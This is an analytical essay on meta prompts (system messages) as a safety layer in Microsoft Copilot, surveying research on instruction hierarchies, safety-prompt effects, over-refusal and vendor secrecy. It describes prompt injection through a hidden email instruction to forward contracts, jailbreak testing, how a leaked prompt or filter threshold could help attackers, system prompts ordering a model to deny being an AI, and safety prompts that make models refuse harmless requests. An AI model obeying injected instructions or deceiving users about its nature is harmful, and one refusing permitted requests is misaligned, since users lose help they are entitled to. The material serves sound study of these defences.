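# Meta prompts as a safety mechanism in AI assistants, and whether outsiders can evaluate them when the vendor withholds the details

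## What a meta prompt is and where it sits in an assistant

A meta prompt is text that the company behind an AI assistant puts into the model's input before anything the user types. It usually gives the assistant a role, subjects to avoid and instructions for handling harmful requests. The user does not normally see it. Developers also call it a system prompt or a system message, and Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, a guide for programmers who build on its Azure cloud, uses the three names interchangeably. Microsoft counts the meta prompt among the safety measures of its Copilot assistants, along with filters that screen the model's input and output. It does not publish the full text of the meta prompt or the details of how the filters are built.

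### The parts of an assistant

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the words that follow a given passage. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions, decline some requests and give certain instructions priority over others. This training takes place before a conversation begins, and during the conversation only the model's input changes. For each turn, the vendor's software assembles a new input, one long text from which the model produces its answer.

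The meta prompt typically goes at the front of the model's input. The earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message come after it, often along with material the software has found by searching the web or the user's files. Microsoft calls this retrieval step grounding. Because the meta prompt is only text in the input, a vendor can rewrite it and somewhat change how the assistant behaves within hours, without retraining the model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) observe in *Prompt Governance?* that providers do change meta prompts at short notice, often as a quick fix after something has gone wrong.

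A content filter is a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as hate speech, violence or self-harm, and it can block a user's message or the assistant's answer. Unlike a meta prompt, it does not depend on the assistant's model following instructions, though it makes mistakes of its own. The deployed assistant that people use consists of the model, the meta prompt, the filters, the search function and the interface.

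Microsoft's developer guide contains a complete half-page meta prompt for a customer service assistant at Contoso Electronics, an invented shop. It first tells the model to answer questions about warranties, returns and order status. It then rules out legal, medical or financial advice and comparisons with competitors, and supplies a fixed reply for questions the assistant cannot answer. The safety lines forbid hateful, violent or sexually explicit content and tell the model to ask for no more personal information than it needs to look up an order. The last group of instructions covers bullet points and friendliness. The rule about competitors, which protects the shop, and the rule about personal data, which protects the customer, are both plain instructions that the model has to follow in the same way.

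Real products show the same mixture, and sometimes a worse one. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products and marked each as protective of users or problematic for them. Nearly every product (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but roughly 40% also had at least one that worked against the user, such as an order never to admit to being an AI language model. Having a meta prompt is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, because a great deal depends on which instructions the prompt contains.

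### What Microsoft means by the word

In its document on Copilot in Bing, the search assistant it launched in 2023, Microsoft (2024) defined the metaprompt as "a program that serves to guide the system's behavior" and added that parts of it help align that behaviour with the company's AI Principles and users' expectations. The transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft (2026) updated on 10 November, keeps the definition almost unchanged but makes "system message" the main term and gives "metaprompt" in brackets as an alternative. In 2024 the sample instruction was to "communicate in the user's language of choice". The 2026 example forbids information or content "that could cause physical, emotional, or financial harm", which looks much more like a safety instruction. Neither example shows what the metaprompt actually contains, because Microsoft writes in both documents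 only that the text "may include" something of the sort.

The word "program" overstates what a meta prompt is. A computer carries out an ordinary program's instructions as written, but a meta prompt is prose, which a model may follow closely, loosely or, if a user is determined to get around it, not at all. Microsoft's own guide warns developers that adversarial prompting can bypass system messages. How reliably models follow them is an empirical question with its own literature.

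Microsoft's application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, lists the principles that the meta prompt is supposed to serve: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are very general, and pasting the word "inclusiveness" into a model's input would probably achieve little, so somebody at Microsoft has to turn the principles into sentences that a model can act on and decide which risks to leave to the filters or to training. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for a user, is slightly more specific. It mentions instructions to decline inappropriate requests and to maintain professional boundaries. The public can thus read the principles and a handful of sample lines, but an assessor would most want to examine how each principle becomes a rule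 with exceptions and a particular wording.

The term has a second, unrelated meaning. In OpenAI's *Prompt generation*, a guide to a tool for developers, a meta-prompt is a prompt used to make a model write or improve another prompt. Researchers also use the word this way. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a meta-prompt that contains a draft prompt, the examples on which that draft failed, and a request for better versions. One text can fit both meanings, since OpenAI's sample code puts its prompt-writing instructions in the system message. The safety question concerns only the first meaning, the vendor's standing instructions to its own assistant.

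Those instructions are seldom the only ones an assistant receives. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack" in which the maker of the model sets baseline rules, the developer of the application adds its own within those limits, and the user's saved preferences come last. An answer can reflect all of these layers, although the people who wrote them cannot fully see one another's text. Microsoft is the vendor of Copilot, for example, but the workplace version runs on models from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and a customer organisation can build agents with further instructions on top. When Copilot declines a request, the cause may be another company's training of the model.

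### One request through Copilot

Suppose someone asks the consumer version of Copilot how much of a common painkiller is too much. The person may be a parent checking a label or may be in danger.

According to Microsoft's transparency note, several input classifiers check the user's message, the conversation history and the system message before they reach a model, to help screen out harmful or inappropriate content. Microsoft wrote the system message itself, so it is presumably included to give the classifiers context. Copilot also has classifiers trained to recognise signs of suicidal intent or self-harm. If one detects a crisis, Copilot breaks off the conversation and shows the user where to find help.

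If the message gets through, the system decides whether the answer needs material from the web and which language model should write it, choosing among models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers. The published account doesn't make clear whether these models all receive the same meta prompt. Microsoft refers to "the system message" in the singular, but advises in its guide for developers that the most effective wording varies with the model. Copilot may well have several versions of its meta prompt, one for each model or group of models, and a user can't tell which one was used.

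The chosen model then writes its answer using the user's message, the recent conversation, any search results the system fetched, and the system message, which is meant at this point to align the answer with Microsoft's principles and with user expectations. A line like the published one about physical harm could affect the answer, as could whatever the model learned about medical questions in training. The two might conflict, because a rule against harmful information, applied bluntly, could keep the maximum safe dose from the parent who needs it.

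The last step is a check on the output. Microsoft's step-by-step paragraph on the consumer version ends with the model's answer, but elsewhere in the same note Microsoft explains that its classifiers flag harmful content in both users' prompts and generated responses. Microsoft states explicitly that the workplace version runs the model's response through content classifiers and security, compliance and privacy checks before returning it to the user. If content is flagged, Copilot may withhold the answer or steer the user towards another topic.

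When a person asks about the painkiller and gets no figure, the cause may therefore be an input classifier, the meta prompt, the model's training or the output check. These can look much the same to the user. Somebody who wants to fix the problem, or to know whether the protection would still work if the model changed, needs to know which one it was. The difficulty of telling them apart is one reason people disagree about whether to judge the parts separately or the assistant as a whole.

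### Who can see what

Microsoft is in the best position to find out. It states in its assurance documentation that it takes operational responsibility for Copilot's full application stack, including the safety systems. Its staff can presumably read the meta prompt, compare it with earlier versions and run the assistant without it. But Microsoft may not know everything about the models it buys from other companies, and it refers readers to the makers' documents for information on their training data.

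An organisation that buys Copilot for its staff, such as a ministry, can see much of how they use it. Administrators can read prompts and responses in Purview, a set of compliance tools from Microsoft. The audit logs record who used Copilot and when, which files it opened, the model's name and version, and whether a message looked like a jailbreak, an attempt to get the model to disregard its rules. The common properties Microsoft lists for these logs don't include the meta prompt's text or version number, so an administrator could use them to find out that the model had changed, but not that Microsoft had rewritten its instructions.

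Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, which covers the workplace chat product, lists the logging of the answer one step before the final safety checks. If the steps happen in that order, blocked answers would remain in the organisation's records, where an assessor could count them. But the page also describes safety checks running throughout the process, so the listed order may just be a simplification.

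The user sees the conversation. In Copilot Chat, the user can also see the exact search queries sent to Bing, but only for 24 hours and not in the chat panes inside programs such as Word. Microsoft tells its own employees that Copilot's guidelines may change and that a request that works today may fail tomorrow. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) finds that users of AI assistants typically have no access to the content or design of system prompts, though some companies have begun to publish certain prompts, sometimes after public pressure.

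An outside auditor with no special arrangement has a user's account and the vendor's published documents. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that existing audit methods look at training data, mechanisms and outputs, and argues that system prompts are another layer that any audit must take into account. An auditor with a user's account can examine them only through their effects, which falls short of that recommendation.

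| Party | Can normally see | Cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Meta prompt and earlier versions, filter settings, results of internal tests | Full training details of models from other companies |
| Customer organisation | Staff prompts and answers, files the assistant opened, model name and version, jailbreak flags | Text of the meta prompt, dates of changes to it, inner workings of the filters |
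| User | Own prompts and answers, links to sources, some search queries | Meta prompt, filter decisions, which component caused a refusal |
| Outside auditor | What a user sees, plus the vendor's public documents | Meta prompt, filters and internal logs, unless the vendor or a customer grants access |

A vendor can publish its meta prompt, and a large enough customer can negotiate for more than the standard documents. Otherwise, only the vendor knows the meta prompt's wording, where it enters the process, which models it applies to, and when it last changed. What can outsiders know about a safety component without these details?

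## How written instructions steer a model, and how well

Outsiders can learn a good deal about meta prompts in general, because researchers can write their own, attach them to a model and count what changes. These experiments measure how strongly such prompts steer different models and how many harmless requests the models refuse as a result, but they don't reveal the wording of Copilot's meta prompt.

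### Shifting the odds

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model computes again with that token added to the input. Write s for the meta prompt, x for the conversation so far and y for a complete answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of that answer, given s and x, is

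p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The meta prompt appears in every factor on the right. When a vendor rewrites it, any of those factors can change, and some answers become more likely while others become less likely.

Adding the Contoso shop's rule against comparisons with competitors to s makes a polite refusal to compare much more likely and a comparison much less likely. A comparison is still possible, because the model's arithmetic gives every token at least a tiny probability and no step in the computation checks the finished answer against the rule. If the rule cut the share of answers that contain a comparison from 30% to 1% (invented figures), a shop that received a million such questions would still send out about 10,000 comparisons. The vendor can remove the randomness by having the software always pick the most likely token, but the answer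 then depends entirely on x, and a slightly different question may get a different answer.

Unlike a content filter, a meta prompt can change the tone of an answer or get the model to ask what the user means, but it can't withhold an answer that the model has already written. According to the programmer Simon Willison, xAI made a quick fix to the meta prompt of its Grok chatbot in July 2025. The drawback of such fixes is that a sentence added to solve one problem also becomes part of the input for every other question.

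### Learning which instructions come first

The formula gives s no more authority than x. Only special markers in the input show where the vendor's message stops and the user's begins. The vendor's message takes priority only if the model learned in training to prioritize it.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes an early method for training models to rank instructions by their source. It compares the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. The researchers proposed ranking system messages first, users' messages second, and text from web pages and other tools last. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to respond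 as if the whole request had come from the top. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of conflict deliberately left out of the training data. It also worked far better than describing the ranking in a system message. A vendor therefore can't make a model obey a meta prompt through wording alone if the model hasn't already learned to rank its instructions.

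*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), a later OpenAI paper, defines the ideal way for a model to follow ranked instructions. The definition starts with all possible answers and goes down the ranking, keeping at each level only the answers that satisfy that level's instructions and skipping any instruction that would leave none. An ideal model would give zero probability to every answer outside the final set, which is roughly what people imagine when they hear that an assistant has rules. Training only brings a model closer to this ideal. Guo and colleagues had one model write conflicting messages while GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, learned to resist them, and short programs graded the replies. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid testers who then tried to make the retrained model break its instructions succeeded on 11.7% of their tasks, compared with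 36.2% for the original model.

Other papers vary this training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the system's and the user's instructions relate before answering, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. In all these methods, following the ranking is still learned behavior. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that people often compare the ranking to privilege in computing, which the operating system enforces, but that the ranking isn't programmed into the model and can fail by accident.

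Some models have barely learned to put the system message above the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system message in a conflict, those that favour the user, and those for which the source makes no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, usually followed the user. Yet the researchers could predict from its internal state which one it would follow, and by pushing that state in a suitable direction they raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. This is limited evidence, since they tested one model on four conflicts over matters such as formatting and style, but it suggests that a model can register a conflict internally and still resolve it the wrong way.

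### What a safety prompt changes inside a model

A safety instruction might make a model better at recognising harmful requests, or it might just make it readier to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues tested which in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024). They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched pairs, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They gave the questions to eight small open models, first with no safety prompt and then with each of three safety prompts. For every question, they recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the input, which is the list of numbers from which it computes the first token of its answer. They then reduced these states to the two dimensions along which they varied most.

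Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate clusters when the models had no safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. It moved both clusters in similar directions, generally towards the region where refusals were common, and shifted the models' answers the same way. The table gives results for five of the eight models, with and without the safety prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2.

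| Model | Harmful questions answered, without → with prompt | Harmless questions refused, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| orca-2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| openchat-3.5-1210 | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |

For orca-2, the prompt's benefits far outweighed its drawbacks. Llama-2-chat had already been through heavy safety training and gave no harmful answers without the prompt, so adding it only increased needless refusals fivefold. The wording also mattered. With a shortened version of the same prompt, mistral-instruct-v0.1 still answered 55% of the harmful questions.

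These are small models from 2023, and a two-dimensional picture could miss a subtler improvement in recognition, although Zheng and colleagues looked at further dimensions and didn't find one. The best later check looks at behaviour. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrowed a method that psychologists use to separate how well a witness can tell faces apart from how willing the witness is to point at somebody. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

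d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells safe from unsafe better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. In all 13, prompts that stressed refusal produced a lower c than prompts that stressed answering. Replacing vague prompts with explicit ones that included a fallback for doubtful cases lowered average c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d′ (2.36 to 2.41). With the explicit prompts, a model with exactly those averages would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%.

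The kind of prompt had a small effect on d′, so Zheng and colleagues' conclusion is slightly too strong, but d′ differed far more between models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that prompts could move models towards responses other than refusing. A prompt that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and one that asked for safe alternatives raised their share from 2.8% to 6.8%.

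Their results are least reliable for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 different requests because of cost. A small model labelled the responses, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with 68.6% of the labels. I trust the shared direction of the results across 13 models much more than the figure for any one model.

### The price in refused requests

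If a safety prompt mostly makes a model readier to refuse, then over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests, is a normal side effect. *PsychoSafe* (2026) gives an example using XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones built on the same patterns. Adding a safety prompt without retraining the model raised refusals of the unsafe questions from 59.0% to 78.5% and refusals of the safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms, d′ (how well the model distinguishes unsafe questions from safe ones) rose only slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.5, while c (its bias against refusing) fell from 0.44 to about zero.

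Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the people asking mean harm. If nine in ten such questions are innocent, then out of 1,000, the prompt makes the model refuse about 20 more harmful requests and about 97 more harmless ones. Those 97 may well include a parent asking for the maximum dose of a painkiller. Since XSTest consists of questions that look dangerous, the model should refuse harmless questions far less often in everyday use. Still, a vendor that reports only how many harmful answers its prompt prevented leaves out how many harmless questions the prompt caused the model to refuse.

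Training can make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues included training tasks in which a request looks forbidden but isn't, and refusing counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model's average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Wallace and colleagues had found the same problem two years earlier, when their model got worse on two tests made of harmless messages that resembled attacks.

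Zheng and colleagues tried to improve the prompt itself by replacing its words with adjustable numbers. They tuned these numbers to make refusal more likely for harmful questions and less likely for harmless ones. On a separate test, compliance with harmful requests fell from 10.3% with Meta's written prompt to 1.4% with the tuned one. Nobody can read such a prompt, so publishing it would tell the public very little.

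Most vendors have to steer their models with written instructions. For models that refuse too often, Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* recommends removing constraints that don't apply and stating explicitly what help is allowed. The developer then keeps retesting and adjusting until the balance seems right. A finished meta prompt therefore reflects a decision about how many harmless requests the model may refuse, but readers can't tell from the wording alone what the developer decided.

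### From a principle to a line of text

Copilot's meta prompt is supposed to serve principles such as inclusiveness, and the same templates give a rare public view of how such a principle becomes an instruction. The templates are for developers who build their own assistants, so Copilot's text may be different.

Microsoft starts from its principles on disability and accessibility and names some harms a model could cause, such as using slurs, denying disabled people's rights or portraying them as victims. It then offers separate meta prompt lines for each model. The three for GPT-5 prohibit making or completing jokes about people with disabilities, calling a disability an "impairment", and using "disorder" outside a medical context. The eleven for Llama 4 include a ban on content that supports excluding disabled people from voting, employment or education, and an order to refute harmful stereotypes.

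Inclusiveness also concerns whether a blind employee can use the assistant with a screen reader, and no sentence in a meta prompt can arrange that. The meta prompt reduces the principle to a rule about language, and that rule is cruder than the idea behind it. If a comedian who uses a wheelchair wants help with a routine about her own life, the GPT-5 text forbids the joke. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities uses the word "impairments" to describe whom it protects, so an assistant that follows the text to the letter can't quote that description. Microsoft says that "impairment" may be suitable in some regions and tells developers to pick the lines that fit their audience, but the line itself contains "never" and no exceptions. A capable model may make a sensible exception anyway, but then the good result comes from its training, and the model has broken the written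 rule.

The differences between the models' instructions are also hard to interpret from outside. The line about rights, arguably the closest of all to the principle, appears for Llama 4, Grok 4 and two of Microsoft's own models but not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft may have found that those two follow the principle without it, or it may have overlooked the point. The templates include no test results that would show which. Someone who obtained only the GPT-5 lines could easily misjudge them, because the importance of a missing instruction depends on how the model behaves without it.

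### When instructions conflict

The experiments that first made people doubt system prompts used deliberately trivial conflicts. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) took 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added two contradictory instructions to each. The system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The paper tried six kinds of conflict on every task, then swapped the system and user instructions and tried them again, for a total of 1,200 tests. A program could check every answer.

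Given one instruction at a time, the six models complied in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the system and user messages conflicted, the models followed the system message on average only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time. GPT-4o followed it 40.8% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 45.8%. Adding the words "you must always follow this constraint" made most models follow the system message more often, though not reliably. All six tended towards lowercase text and answers of more than ten sentences, regardless of which message had asked for them.

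A user who asks for a short post probably should get one, and a model that lets users override a length rule might still follow its safety rules. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that safety rules could behave differently, and they tested models from 2024 in single exchanges. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) partly addresses both points. The researchers, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 model configurations through 499 conflicts between system and user instructions, five times each. The conflicts covered formatting, forbidden topics, confidential data, accuracy and the use of tools.

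Average compliance with the system message was 84.6%. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, while the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. Models kept to limits on topic and attitude well (93.8% on average) but did much worse when told to use no tools at all (53.2%). They succeeded in 96.6% of control cases without a conflict, so the good scores don't come from refusing everything. These tests differ from those of Geng and colleagues, so comparing the two sets of results can't give an exact rate of progress. Still, many models of 2024 could fairly be said to ignore system prompts, whereas the best models of 2026 mostly follow them.

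McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the rule, which makes their study unusually useful for judging meta prompts. Models followed a plainly stated rule in 78.3% of the direct conflicts, and in 93.2% when the prompt also told them to disregard attempts to override it. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, much as the Contoso prompt supplies a fixed reply, and the average fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because the third version required the model both to follow the rule and to give the prescribed refusal, and readers can't tell from the combined score which one failed.

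The study also tested instructions hidden in material that a tool returns, which are a real risk for an assistant that searches a user's email. The researchers varied how firmly the system prompt warned the model not to trust such material. On average, a detailed warning raised the success rate from 63.4% to 76.2%. The rate rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but barely changed for Qwen 3 235B (5.4% without the warning, 5.5% with it). The same warning can therefore be a major safeguard in one model and have almost no effect in another. Copilot chooses among models from several developers, so its meta prompt can't be judged apart from the models that receive it.

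### Many rules and long conversations

Models can fail to follow a system prompt even when nothing contradicts it. Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring the model to produce certain text under a certain condition. The models did reasonably well with a few rules, but the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did particularly well by comparison.

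The real prompts that Mu and colleagues gathered from two public collections of assistants had an average of 5.1 rules, counting only rules with a clear pass or fail. Microsoft's suggested lines on disability for Llama 4 come to more than twice that number, before the developer adds any on violence, privacy or the assistant's purpose. Keeping every rule gets harder as the list grows. If a model keeps each of 20 rules with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it keeps all of them in only 36% of the answers to which they all apply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that performance also depends on an instruction's place in the list and the length of the input.

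Long conversations can also weaken a meta prompt's effect. The meta prompt stays in the input at every turn, but it makes up a smaller share of the input as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models drift noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input against one another, gives the meta prompt less weight as other text accumulates.

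*StateWise* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B respected 88.7% of the constraints in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Asking it in the system prompt to list the current constraints before each answer made the results worse, because its lists were almost always wrong. *SEQUOR* (2026) used conversations of 50 turns and found that performance declined even with only one constraint to remember. When constraints were added or changed at random points, performance fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last.

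Some studies find that the decline levels off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from their original goals and found that the drift stabilised, and that occasional reminders lowered the level at which it settled. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) also found that adherence stopped changing after the second turn. Studies that report continued decline and those that report a plateau measure different things over different lengths of conversation, so both findings may be right for their own settings. The studies also deal largely with constraints on style, format and goals. A rule about self-harm may not fade at the same speed, and safety training may well keep the model following it even when the prompt no longer does.

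Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt seems to help. *Instruction Capacity* reports that in many cases this brings compliance back to between 90% and 100%. A vendor could repeat the instruction at every turn without users seeing it. An outsider who read Copilot's meta prompt but did not know whether the software repeats it would lack a detail that can change compliance considerably.

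### What the developers report

The most direct evidence about a product would be an ablation, in which its developer runs the same tests with and without the safety text. xAI has published some findings of this kind. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) discusses how the model treats harmful requests when the system prompt includes the company's refusal policy. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the system prompt made the model less willing to carry out harmful tasks as an agent, and that a warning against jailbreaks greatly reduced their success. These statements indicate the direction of the effects but don't quantify them.

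Two later documents give figures but no such comparison in their results tables. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 5% to 7% of harmful chat requests, depending on the version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) puts the rate at zero in chat but at 30% on AgentHarm, a test in which the model has to carry out harmful tasks with tools. This gap is a reason not to judge an agent such as Copilot Cowork by how it chats. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives every agent the same basic system prompt and adds either nothing, a paragraph about checking that actions are authorised, or a paragraph that encourages the use of tools. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the added paragraph. A vendor could run the same test on its real meta prompt at little expense.

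Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models, so outsiders can compare how the models behave with and without them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) made this comparison for unwanted habits that models pick up from quirks in their training data. Adding the published prompts greatly reduced the failures without eliminating them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the instructions themselves were responsible or whether the mere presence of extra text was enough. A comparison with an equally long but irrelevant prompt would help separate the two explanations.

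OpenAI's figures come from Guo and colleagues, who put a safety policy for each category of harm into the system prompt and tested the models on difficult conversations representative of real use. The retrained GPT-5-Mini with the policy was safer in every category than the original model, whether or not the original had the policy too, and it stayed about as helpful. The main result, a fall in unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, compares two different models, so it reflects the training at least as much as the text. They also found that most of the extra safeguards they tried, such as repeating the higher-ranking instruction, helped the original model but did little for the retrained one, and some made the retrained model less robust. A vendor that has tuned a meta prompt for one model may therefore need to retest it, or even trim it, when switching to a new model.

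Microsoft has made the strongest claim and given the least evidence for it. Citing internal research, it wrote on its Tech Community site that "a strong metaprompt makes a huge difference", and that conditional instructions, which tell the model what to do in a particular situation, often work better than simply forbidding something. The results are in charts, and the text around them doesn't include numbers, model names or an explanation of how Microsoft ran the tests. The general claim is believable, given that McCauley and colleagues gained 15 points by rewording a rule. The advice about conditional instructions seems inconsistent with Microsoft's own templates on disability, where most lines begin with "Never".

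In the same post Microsoft tells developers not to use metaprompts in isolation, and to combine them with several different kinds of control.

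## The vendor's case for judging the meta prompt and the content filter as one system

Microsoft advises against using meta prompts in isolation, which suggests that they shouldn't be evaluated in isolation either. If a vendor never meant the meta prompt to work alone, testing it alone measures a system that no user will encounter. On this view, an outsider who wants to know whether Copilot is safe should send it requests and judge the answers, without needing to know what the meta prompt and the content filter each contribute.

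Microsoft's own documents don't quite describe the meta prompt and the content filter as a single mechanism. The application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot puts classifiers and metaprompting under one heading but calls them "two examples of mitigations". Belghmidi, in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, reproduces a letter from Microsoft to SLM, the unit of the Dutch Ministry of Justice that deals with the government's strategic suppliers. In it Microsoft promises to look into ways for customers to assess the impact of "RAI mechanisms" (RAI is short for responsible AI), without separating one mechanism from another. So Microsoft presents the two components together as responsible AI checks, and the case for judging them together doesn't require them to be a single mechanism.

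### The answer that reaches the user

The text that appears on the screen is what harms or protects a person. The user is equally safe whether the meta prompt keeps the model from drafting a dangerous answer or a filter withholds the draft. Needless refusals also do the same harm whichever component causes them, as when a parent can't find out the maximum dose of a painkiller. Only a test of the whole product counts every refusal.

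In its application card for Copilot, Microsoft stresses the importance of considering the whole application, including its users and their environment, and says it ran its evaluations with the safety components already in place. Testers used adversarial prompts to look for hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content, leaks of protected material and successful jailbreaks, among other things. Language models and classifiers graded the answers, and people tested by hand where necessary. A good result was a refusal or redirection that held up when the testers varied the prompt.

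Microsoft explains in the card how it tested Copilot but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how well Copilot did. The grading is also a weak point. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes work by the company's own researchers, who found significant problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to judge another, serious enough to make conclusions about a system's safety unreliable. Microsoft is right to test the final output, but such tests still depend on somebody recognising a harmful answer.

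### Layers that cover for each other

Microsoft explains in the same report that it uses several layers because people who use AI for harm tend to keep trying new ways around the guardrails. Suppose an employee receives an email with a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. Microsoft lists several defences against this kind of attack. Classifiers try to detect the planted instruction, and a hardened system prompt makes the model less likely to obey it. A technique called spotlighting helps the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and access permissions limit the damage if the attack succeeds. In Copilot Cowork, the user also has to approve an email before it goes out, unless the original request gave permission.

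An auditor might find that the meta prompt stops only three quarters of such attacks, about the average that McCauley and colleagues measured with a detailed warning. That would be alarming if the meta prompt were the only defence. With four other defences in place, the contracts may be fairly safe, and a report on the meta prompt alone would be misleading.

Microsoft describes the meta prompt and the content filters in Bing Image Creator as backstops to each other. People often picture only the filters in that role, but system-level messages also nudge the model towards caution in uncertain cases, partly because blocking every doubtful request would make the product less useful.

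A vendor may also want to move a rule between the meta prompt and the content filter. Copilot isn't supposed to judge employees based on their workplace messages, and Kimmijser (2026), writing for Microsoft in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, says a filter helps prevent this. Microsoft could also try to prevent it with a line in the meta prompt. If it replaced one with the other and managers still received as few of these judgments as before, it would see no reason for an auditor to object.

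Nor can an auditor simply combine separate scores. Take 1,000 harmful test requests and some invented figures. With neither protection, the assistant gives 200 harmful answers. The meta prompt alone reduces this to 40. The filter alone lets 30 of the 200 through, so it misses 15%. If it also missed 15% of the 40, six harmful answers would reach the user. But those 40 come from requests that got past the meta prompt, perhaps because of some odd wording, and answers to oddly worded requests may be harder for the filter too. If it misses half of them, 20 reach the user. In symbols,

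P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model writes it) × P(filter misses it | model wrote it),

where the model has the meta prompt in its input. The last factor depends on which harmful answers the model still writes under those conditions, and a standard collection of harmful texts won't supply it. Testing the two components together gives the correct total directly. This is the best technical argument for whole-system evaluation, and it holds even if the vendor has nothing to hide.

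### Change and secrecy

Microsoft also regularly changes Copilot to improve existing mitigations and add new ones, according to the application card. Across the company, it carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. A study of one version of the meta prompt could be out of date by the time anyone reads it, but an auditor can rerun a set of test requests after every change. Microsoft argues in the transparency report that static assessments and evaluations of individual models work less well when risk comes from how models, tools and permissions combine.

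A whole-system test goes out of date just as fast, though. A result from March may be useless in April if Microsoft rewrote the meta prompt in between, and an outsider who can't see the version number won't know to test again. Frequent change is a good reason to repeat tests, but it is also a reason to publish a log of changes, which vendors who make this argument don't usually mention.

The argument for secrecy is more specific. An attacker who has the exact meta prompt can run it on the same model through a developer's account and test thousands of attacks without touching Copilot. The attacker can also see which subjects the rules leave out and imitate the phrasing of the vendor's instructions. With a copy of the filter's classifier and its blocking threshold, an attacker could keep rewording a request until its score fell below the threshold. A vendor can also give a commercial reason,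 since a competitor could easily copy a few pages of text that may have taken months of testing to produce.

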